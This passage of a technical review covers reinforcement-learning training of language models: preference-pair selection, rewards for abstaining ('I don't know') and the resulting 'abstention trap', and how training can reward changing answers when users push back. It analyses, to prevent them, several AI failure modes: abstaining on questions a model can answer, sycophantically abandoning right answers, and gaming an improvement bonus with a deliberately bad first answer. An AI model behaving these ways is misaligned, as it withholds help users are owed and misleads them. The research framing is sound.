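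MixDPO came first or tied for first in every row, but its results depend on which pairs the model imitates. Extending imitation from 7,387 pairs to about 30,700 lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 3.8%. Using DPO on the hardest tenth of the pairs and imitation on the next tenth lowered it from 14.4% to 8.7%, which supports treating the hardest pairs differently. With Llama, MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

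Choosing pairs is even harder when nobody has ranked the answers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that personalized writing usually lacks such rankings, and that DPO can then improve its objective while the writing gets worse. The same can happen with clear ratings, for instance when raters prefer answers that agree with them.

### Choosing pairs during training

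The experiments so far used fixed datasets. In online DPO, the current model writes the answers, and a judge labels new pairs during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing those pairs carefully helps. Its method picks the requests on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Because it favours uncertain requests but large margins rather than small ones, it doesn't directly test either side of the dispute.

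Across several judges and models with up to 7 billion parameters, this selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well. Selection did prevent some collapses. On a harmlessness task with one safety judge, some Gemma-2B runs with random pairs failed badly, which lowered the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points. The average didn't fall with selected pairs.

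Their results also show why the choice of judge matters. With a weak reward model as the judge, win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Gao and colleagues used a stronger judge, ArmoRM, and their main result also holds with GPT-4-Turbo. But a higher win rate alone doesn't show that leaving out hard pairs made a model better overall.

The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters. If the share of the data that gives the best results keeps rising with model size, there may be little reason other than wrong labels to drop hard pairs when training much larger models. Oh and colleagues leave open how selection would affect models with 70 billion parameters or more.

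## Rewarding "I don't know"

When a model can't answer a question, "I don't know" is usually better than a confident mistake. The rewards described so far can't teach a model to say it, because the checker marks an abstention as wrong. Some researchers have therefore given abstention its own reward. The model can then learn from groups with no right answers, which GRPO would otherwise ignore. But this also creates a new way for unsolved questions to dominate training.

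### Why guessing pays

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward for answering is the success rate p, and the reward for abstaining is 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining even if p is 0.1%, and no worse if p is zero. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models make things up. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues summarize the proposed remedy as penalizing errors and giving abstention partial or zero credit.

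GRPO strengthens the incentive to guess. Under a right/wrong reward, an abstention never scores above a wrong answer in its group and always scores below a right one, so training can only make abstaining less likely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who recommended dropping hard preference pairs.) One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and on none afterwards. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

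### The abstention threshold

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is more than a if

p > (1 + a)/2

| Reward for abstaining, a | Answer only if p is above | Best response at p = 20% | At p = 40% | At p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| 0 | 50% | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |
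| 0.5 | 75% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Setting a to −1 makes an abstention as bad as a wrong answer and lowers the threshold to zero. The rule assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. In practice, training has to teach it both to recognize questions it is likely to get wrong and to abstain on them.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a = 0. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, a right/wrong reward gives both an advantage of zero. The three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model learns to prefer abstaining.

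Abstention can be rewarded even in a group that contains a right answer, although Wei and colleagues describe it as penalized there. In a group with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, the average reward is −0.375. The right answer's advantage is +1.98, each abstention's is +0.54 and each wrong answer's is −0.90. The model therefore learns to abstain more whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, even if one of its answers was right.

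They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers. Nearly all other responses are abstentions.

| Model and setting | Before training | Right/wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
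| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

The three-way reward eliminated most of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the right/wrong reward. The abstentions matched the difficulty of the questions fairly well. Llama abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

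Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, with Llama on CRAG. The right-answer column follows from the other two.

| a | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a = 0 is best, but they score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, a = 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

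### How unsolved questions can take over

If a = 0 and the average success rate is 20%, always answering earns −0.6 per question, while always abstaining earns 0. Suppose this average comes from 20 questions with a success rate of 90% and 80 with a rate of 2.5%. The best policy, answering the first 20 and abstaining on the rest, earns 0.16 per question. But a model that starts by answering everything can get most of the improvement from −0.6 to 0.16 by abstaining on everything, without learning to tell the questions apart.

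GRPO strongly reinforces abstention. If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would. Under a right/wrong reward, this group would have no effect. The 80 hard questions now produce a strong signal, nearly always in favour of abstaining. Because all questions share the model's parameters, the model may also start abstaining on the 20 it can answer. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

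Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the three-way reward, its accuracy fell early in training at every batch size they tried. With batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question. They also sampled groups from two untrained models. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

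### Why the KL penalty fails to prevent it

Most setups include a KL penalty for straying from the starting model, which might seem to prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues show why it may not. Let s be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Let m be the average reward for answering minus the reward for abstaining, so m is −0.6 in the example. The expected gain from answering is s × m. Since s changes with v at the rate s(1 − s), the slope of this gain is

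s(1 − s) × m

For a penalty of strength β and starting log-odds v₀, the slope of the penalty has the same factor in front. Together they give

s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

As the model stops answering, s(1 − s) approaches zero, so the gradients from the reward and the penalty both shrink. They cancel at v = v₀ + m/β. With β = 0.01 and m = −0.6, this is 60 below the starting log-odds. If the model initially answered 88% of the time, its probability of answering there is below 10⁻²⁵.

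The total penalty for never answering is also small. For this model, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, while abstaining on everything raises the reward by 0.88 × 0.6 = 0.53. The penalty exceeds this gain only if β is above about 0.25, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range.

Their proof of collapse needs three main conditions:

- The average success rate is below the abstention threshold, so answering everything earns less than abstaining.
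- All questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and the decision can depend on the model's confidence only to a limited degree.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

In their mathematical model, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own parameter, easy questions would have a positive m, and the model would end up close to the threshold rule.

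The speed of the collapse follows from the slope above. When s is small, s(1 − s) is close to s. Leaving out the weak penalty and treating training as continuous time t,

dv/dt ≈ s × m

ds/dt ≈ s² × m

The solution is s ≈ 1/(|m| × t), so the average reward is about −1/t. The full proof allows for questions of different difficulty and finds the same rate up to logarithmic factors. The reward therefore rises steadily towards zero, and a developer who looks only at that curve will see apparent progress and miss that the share of questions answered is falling towards zero.

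This rate applies to REINFORCE and RLOO. Under GRPO, the collapse is faster at first. Once the model answers less than about once per group, a group that provides any signal usually contains one answer, and the rest are abstentions. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of a. The effective threshold is therefore 50%, even if the developer chose a = 0.5 to set it at 75%. Replacing uniform groups, as DAPO does, doesn't help, because the model needs more samples to get the same signal.

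### Evidence for the collapse

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLOO on short factual questions. The model's first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost reward.

On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from practically 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates, in all three runs. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering even though it still knew the answers. In a control run, they switched off only the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, and the median stayed at 1. This is strong evidence that hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

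A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 updates. Under the theory, such a recovery is possible but can take extremely long.

A separate experiment fits the first condition well. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, varying the reward for abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5%.

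| a | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained on most questions only when the threshold was above its original accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and it never abstained on more than half of the questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be sampling error.

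The first condition isn't enough to cause a full collapse, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama was right on only 41% of the questions it attempted before training. That is below the threshold for a = 0, yet the trained model still answered 46% of the questions in the run they report as their main result. Che and colleagues designed their question mixtures to cause a collapse and did not test refusals in the model's own words. Real models may also have better signals of their own confidence than the theory assumes.

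### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the expected reward is highest when c equals the true success rate, p. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and shows "I don't know" to the user whenever c is below it.

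The constant α, the weight on being right, must be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that has success rate p and reports its confidence accurately earns 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 when p is 20% and 1 when p is zero. It could therefore gain reward by getting worse at hard questions. With α = 2, it earns 1.24 when p is 20% and 1 when p is zero, so it gains reward by improving.

This reward treats unsolved questions differently. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns to lower its confidence but keeps trying to answer. Coverage is the share of questions on which the model's confidence clears the threshold. In three runs with α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended its only run with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. For both models, a small added component read the confidence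 from the model's internal activity. It is unclear from these runs whether the method also works when the model states its confidence in words.

### KARL

Other methods keep abstention in training but reward it only when the model seems unable to answer. Wei and colleagues made a fixed list of the questions that the untrained model had failed 256 times, and gave abstention a reward of +1 on those questions. With Llama, average accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and the share of wrong answers didn't improve. They suspect the list went out of date as the model learned.

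KARL makes the judgement again for each group:

1. Sample eight responses to the question.
2. If any of them is right, give right answers +1, and wrong answers and abstentions −1.
3. If none is right, give abstentions +1 and wrong answers −1.

This reward alone could still lead to the abstention trap, so Gao and colleagues divide training into two equal stages. In the first, a random half of the questions use an ordinary right/wrong reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward.

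The table gives results on Natural Questions, as percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right/wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL kept more right answers than the three-way reward on both models, but whether it is better overall depends on the score. KARL scores higher on both models under Gao and colleagues' reliability score, which heavily penalizes frequent abstention. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8).

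The method also needs hard questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions with a success rate near 10% worked about as well as training on the standard set. So unsolved questions are useful for teaching a model when to abstain, even if it never learns to answer them.

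### REIN

REIN, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses groups of 16. Each response contains a draft answer, a judgement of whether the draft is reliable, and a final answer or abstention. The main rewards are:

- 8 for a right final answer.
- 4 more for a right final answer, which by definition puts the question within the model's ability.
- −4 for abstaining if another response in the group is right.
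- +4 for abstaining if no response in the group is right.
- +2 or −2 for judging the draft correctly or incorrectly.

A right answer therefore earns 12 before the smaller rewards for judgement and format, while a successful abstention earns only 4. The prompt offers "I don't know" as an option only at first, so later in training the model has to decide to abstain without a reminder.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Adding the abstention reward to GRPO lowered wrong answers from 15.2% to 9.2% of all questions, while right answers barely changed, from 84.6% to 84.3%. Also adding the reward for judging the draft raised right answers to 85.0%. On the harder MATH problems, which were not used in training, the full method abstained on 3.2% of problems at the easiest level and 31.8% at the hardest.

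REIN's weights partly explain why this downside is small. If all the other responses in a group attempt an answer, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the success rate is below about 4% under REIN, compared with about 20% under KARL.

### Questions the model stops trying

Both methods label a question as beyond the model's ability after a handful of failures, but many solvable questions will produce that many failures by chance. When the model abstains on such a question, it makes fewer attempts, so the next group of responses is more likely to confirm the label. If the model always attempts an answer and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight responses contains at least one right answer 34% of the time. If the model abstains nine times in ten, this falls to 4%.

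Abstention can thus reinforce itself. KARL's 20% threshold assumes that the other seven responses are all attempts. If each has a 50% chance of being an abstention, correct answers are rarer, and the rewards favour abstaining at any success rate below about 31%. If the other seven are always abstentions, the rewards favour abstaining even on a question the model would answer correctly 90% of the time.

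Gao and colleagues' results on group size fit this concern. With groups of four, Llama abstained on 56.8% of questions and answered 32.2% correctly. With groups of eight, it abstained on 40.6% and answered 42.7% correctly. Groups of 16 brought no further improvement. REIN didn't show this pattern. It abstained slightly less with groups of four than with groups of 16, perhaps because fewer small groups contained an abstention to reward.

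Some of the abstentions replace right answers. When Gao and colleagues used the first stage of KARL for the whole run, Llama answered 50.6% of the questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly. Switching to the second stage halfway lowered these to 42.7% and 16.7%, so about one in three of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if errors do little harm and the user can check them.

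REIN loses fewer correct answers by abstaining. Of 3,220 test responses, 262 ended without an answer, and 33 of those had a correct draft. But in about 22% of its abstentions on MATH problems, the model could solve the problem at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who wants the model to learn to solve such problems should keep sampling attempts at them.

The opposite habit, answering every question, is just as hard to reverse. When Gao and colleagues used only the right/wrong reward in KARL's first stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back. Jha and colleagues found that rewarding abstention on MATH problems had no effect on Granite, because it almost never abstained before training and so almost never received the reward. They tried to solve this by first fine-tuning Granite to say "I don't know" on the MATH questions it had got wrong. With a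 = 0, it then abstained on 96.1% of the problems and solved only 1.9%, down from about half before any training.

Some questions were labelled as beyond the model's ability, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report how many of them the model would have learned to solve without the abstention reward. They could test this by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the reward and one without, and then requiring both to answer. If the copy trained with the reward solved fewer of the questions that were unsolved at the start, the reward would have reduced what the model learned to solve, as well as how often it answered.

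## How training can reward changing an answer when challenged

An abstention reward applies to the model's first response, but a user can object to it and ask again. Training on hard questions could teach the model to change its answer whenever someone objects. The likelihood of this depends on how often the first answer is right and how often a changed answer is right.

### When changing pays

In one kind of two-turn episode, the model answers a question, a user challenges the answer whether or not it is right, and the model answers again. The checker scores only the last answer, with the usual reward of 1 or 0.

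Let c be the probability that the first answer is right, and v the probability that a changed answer is right when the first was wrong. A model that always holds its answer earns c on average. A model that always changes loses every right answer and recovers a share v of the wrong ones, so it earns (1 − c)v. Changing therefore pays if

(1 − c)v > c

c < v/(1 + v)

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess among the other three gives v = 1/3, so changing the answer raises the expected reward only if c is below 1/4, meaning the model's first answer is less likely to be right than a random guess. If the user names the right answer whenever the model is wrong, and the model adopts it, v is 1 and the threshold rises to 1/2.

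When the challenge is only "Are you sure?", v depends on what the model can do without help. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges turned right answers to short factual questions into wrong ones but didn't correct wrong answers, which puts v near zero. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that an uninformative challenge can still help if the model has room to reason before it replies. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the models corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers under pushback. v may be higher than these figures, because they also count the cases where a model kept its wrong answer. A v of 0.125 would put the threshold at 11%.

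Changing an answer can increase the expected reward even when the model has no new information, because it rules out one wrong answer. Take the earlier question on which the model answers A 70% of the time, B 29% and C, the right answer, 1%. Suppose that after a challenge it picks one of the two answers it didn't give, in proportion to their original probabilities. After A, it reaches C with probability 0.01/0.30, or 3.3%. After B, it does so with probability 0.01/0.71, or 1.4%. The expected reward is 0.027 for changing and 0.01 for keeping the first answer. Changing does better here because the model gives one wrong answer most of the time. If it spread its answers evenly over 100 possibilities, the two expected rewards would be the same.

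### Seventy hard questions and thirty easy ones

Suppose a training set has 70 questions with c = 0.1 and 30 with c = 0.9, and v is 1 throughout. Holding earns an average of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and changing earns an average of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

| Policy | 70 hard, 30 easy | 30 hard, 70 easy |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Always change | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Change on hard questions, hold on easy ones | 0.90 | 0.90 |

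A model that can't tell the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong learns to change every answer in the 70/30 set. It then abandons 34 right answers per 100 questions, 27 of them on questions it usually gets right. With the proportions reversed, it learns to keep every answer. A model that can tell the questions apart does better than it would with either policy, and what it learns doesn't depend on the proportions.

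These numbers are illustrative and assume that users challenge every answer, that only the last answer counts, and that the model changes either all its answers or none. Real models can partly distinguish their reliable answers from their unreliable ones. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models that started with a wrong answer changed it up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% for right answers.

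The assumption that v = 1 matters most. For the 70/30 set, changing the answer earns more reward than keeping it only if v is above 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, which a bare challenge is unlikely to reach. For changing to earn more, hard questions would have to make up more than 81% of the set if v = 1/3, and almost 99% if v = 0.125. The example is therefore a much better description of training in which the user's objections contain useful corrections than of training in which they are empty.

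Giving hard questions extra weight has the same effect as adding more of them. In the 30/70 set with v = 1, changing gains 0.8 on each hard question and loses 0.8 on each easy one, so holding earns more reward as long as hard questions have less than 7/3 times the weight of easy ones. Tripling their weight would switch the model from holding to changing.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. In the 70/30 example, a model that starts by changing half its answers at random gets 66% of its rewards from changed answers, so they are overrepresented.

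### What a retry prompt reveals

So far the user has challenged right and wrong answers equally often, so the challenge has told the model nothing. Suppose instead that users challenge a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a challenged answer is right is

ca/(ca + (1 − c)b)

If a and b are equal, this expression equals c. If a is zero, the expression is zero, however good the model is. Any training setup that ends the episode after a right answer and asks for another attempt only after a wrong one makes a zero. The model then always earns 0 for keeping its answer and v for changing it, on easy and hard questions alike. The wording of the prompt hardly matters, since the model can infer even from "Let's try again" that it was wrong.

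Outside training, users also object to right answers. If 90% of first answers are right (c = 0.9) and users challenge 10% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, a challenged answer is still right 64% of the time. Keeping it earns an average reward of 0.64, while changing it earns at most 0.36. At these rates, a model that learned to treat every objection as proof of an error will do worse than one that ignores all objections.

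*ScRPO* (2025) includes a training stage that uses only questions the model got wrong. Each prompt tells the model that it failed and asks for an analysis and a corrected solution. Only the analysis receives a training signal, which is meant to improve how the model diagnoses mistakes. But because every original answer in this stage is wrong, the model gets no practice at deciding whether it made a mistake.

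### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) told the model after every first attempt that there might be an error and asked it to correct the error, "if any". The prompt didn't reveal whether the first answer was right, and no user supplied an answer.

When Kumar and colleagues trained only the second attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. The 70/30 example predicts the opposite habit, but this result fits the same inequality. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of the test problems at the first attempt before training. If its accuracy on the training problems was similar, always changing its answer could not have earned more reward than always keeping it, at any value of v. Kumar and colleagues add that a model can maximize the reward on its training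 problems by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone, without learning to correct mistakes.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, equal to 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. The second attempt therefore earns:

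| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The −10 for a harmful flip doesn't move the threshold, although it looks like a strong deterrent. Keeping the first answer earns c on average, while changing it earns 11(1 − c)v − 10c. Changing is better if 11(1 − c)v > 11c, which is the original condition multiplied by 11. r₁ is already fixed when the model makes its second attempt, so the bonus only increases the weight on the second answer relative to the first answer and the KL penalty. That can still help the model learn which answers to change.

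A bonus for improvement could also reward a deliberately bad first answer. Across both attempts, a model earns 11 for going from wrong to right but only 2 for being right twice. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a later success can't reinforce an earlier mistake. In *PAG* (2025), where the model also judges its own answers, removing the reward for the first answer created a similar incentive, because the model could write an arbitrary answer and then earn a reward for calling it wrong.

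On 500 MATH problems, asking the original model to check its work lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After SCoRe, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement in the second attempt came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although the trained model also had fewer errors to correct. When the model was trained without the bonus, the second attempt gained 2.6 points instead of 4.4, and without the first stage it gained 2.2.

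### Multi-attempt training and "Try Again"

Later methods use prompts that appear only after errors. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, give the model between one and five attempts at each mathematics problem. After a wrong answer, the prompt states that the answer is wrong and how many attempts remain. A right answer earns 1 at any attempt, a wrong one in the correct format earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1. Because the reward doesn't shrink with each attempt, the model can use early attempts to explore without losing reward.

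Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, reply to each wrong answer with a phrase such as "Try Again". They had found that models trained on single answers often repeat a wrong answer, and they wanted to fix this. When one such model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases.

Their reward for a right answer on turn t is γ^t, with γ = 0.5 in the experiments, so it halves with every extra turn. They also subtract a repetition penalty,

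λ × (1 − E/T)

where E is the number of different answers the model gave, T is the number of turns and λ sets the strength. If the model gives the same answer five times, the penalty is 0.8λ. If it gives five different answers, the penalty is zero even if all of them are wrong.

The following table compares what the methods pay when the first answer is wrong and the model has one more attempt:

| Method | Second answer right | Same wrong answer again | Different wrong answer |
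|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, second attempt | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-attempt training, properly formatted | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Try Again" | 0.25 | −λ/2 | 0 |

Only "Try Again" rewards a new wrong answer more than a repeated one. That makes sense when the model knows its earlier answer was wrong, but it also means that training on a question the model never solves can reinforce changing answers.

Both methods made second attempts more useful. With multi-attempt training, a small Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two. A model trained on single answers improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. With "Try Again", Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of its mathematics test problems within five turns, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. But both tests stop as soon as the model is right, so it never has the chance to change a right answer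 to a wrong one, and a model that abandons every answer when challenged could score just as well.

The benefit may also depend on the setup. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same size of Qwen model on GSM8K with three different rewards, again prompting the model only after errors. None had a clear advantage over single-turn training when the model had eight turns, and all did somewhat worse than single-turn training when it answered without feedback. One reward credited every response in a successful episode, so a wrong first answer earned 1 if a later answer was right. Another gave less for later successes, such as 0.63 on the second turn, and did less harm to performance without feedback. However, the evaluation is hard to interpret because it sampled at temperature zero, which should make eight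 independent answers nearly identical.

### Why unsolved questions may not teach the habit

If both answers are wrong, a reward based only on correctness is 0 whether the model kept its answer or changed it. In a group of eight such episodes, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. The model therefore can't learn to change its answer from a question entirely beyond its ability unless the reward is higher for new answers, as it is with the repetition penalty, or the user supplies the right answer.

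A model can learn the habit of changing its answer when challenged only from questions where its first answer is usually wrong but its answer after a challenge is sometimes right. A question the model cannot answer unaided can still belong to this group if users often correct the model. Training then rewards the model for adopting what the user says, which is sensible on that question but harmful when a user is wrong about an easier one.

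A developer can also penalize harmful flips directly. Suppose changing from a right answer to a wrong one costs an extra h, with no matching bonus for improvement. Changing then earns (1 − c)v − ch, and the threshold falls to

c < v/(1 + v + h)

In the 70/30 example, a penalty of h = 1 lowers the reward for always changing from 0.66 to 0.32, just below the 0.34 for always holding. This prevents the harmful habit of always changing, but a model that still can't tell the questions apart now keeps 66 wrong answers per 100. The penalty works only if training includes challenges to right answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) creates these challenges by starting from a right answer and then disputing it, so that holding earns reward.

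### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of reinforcement learning questions the model cannot yet answer and then measured how often the model changed its answers when challenged. The link between the two is therefore an inference from training incentives, supported by experiments on related kinds of training.

The closest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested supervised fine-tuning on two-attempt solutions to MATH problems. The table gives harmful and corrective flips as percentages of all test problems.

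| Training examples | Harmful flips | Corrective flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, every training example begins with a mistake, and the model abandons more right answers than before. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right nearly eliminates these harmful flips, but also removes about half the corrections. In the fourth row, every example also begins with a mistake, yet harmful flips fell sharply, so training only on mistakes evidently doesn't always make a model more willing to abandon right answers.

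*DICE* (2025) varied the mixture more directly, by training four small models to correct the answers of larger ones. When more of the original answers in the training data were right, the small models kept the answers they were given more often and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. No user challenged the answers, so this result supports the general idea but not the specific link to pressure from users.

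*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) included pressure in the form of another model's arguments. It used preference training on examples of accepting good corrections, resisting bad ones, or a balance of both. Trained only to accept, Llama-3.1-70B kept its right answers 41.7% of the time, down from 54.5%. Trained only to resist, it accepted right corrections 13.7% of the time, down from 61.5%. Balanced training raised these rates to 80.4% and 68.7%. Accept-only training had less effect on the two smaller models. All these examples teach a response to persuasion directly, so they don't show what training on hard questions alone would do.

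In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), a model counting elements up to a limit left out an element equal to the limit. Training corrected the model only where it was wrong, so every correction was to include one more element. The model learned another wrong rule and began to count elements above the limit too. Similarly, a model that is challenged only after errors could learn to change its answer when challenged instead of checking it.

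Other evidence suggests that models can learn to change their answers when challenged without being rewarded for it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that models already abandoned right answers when asked only "Are you sure?" after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions, then told it that its answers were wrong whether or not they were. The model lost 11% of its accuracy before DPO and 22% after, compared with when it was neutrally asked to review its answer. The DPO pairs contained no second turn and came only from reactions that the model had got right at least once in 16 attempts, so neither a reward for changing answers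 nor training on unsolved questions can explain the increase.

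## Measuring and reducing answer changes under pressure

Sycophancy, in the narrow sense that matters for training on hard questions, is changing an answer because a user pushes back without giving new evidence. Counting changed answers measures this poorly, because models also change answers when they are just asked again, and some changes correct mistakes.

### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

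Suppose a model ignores its first answer and samples a new one. If its success rate on the question is 5% and the first answer is right, the second will be wrong 95% of the time. If its success rate is 90%, the second answer will be wrong 10% of the time. The user has no influence in either case, but a raw count of changes from right to wrong would make the model look far more sycophantic on the hard question.

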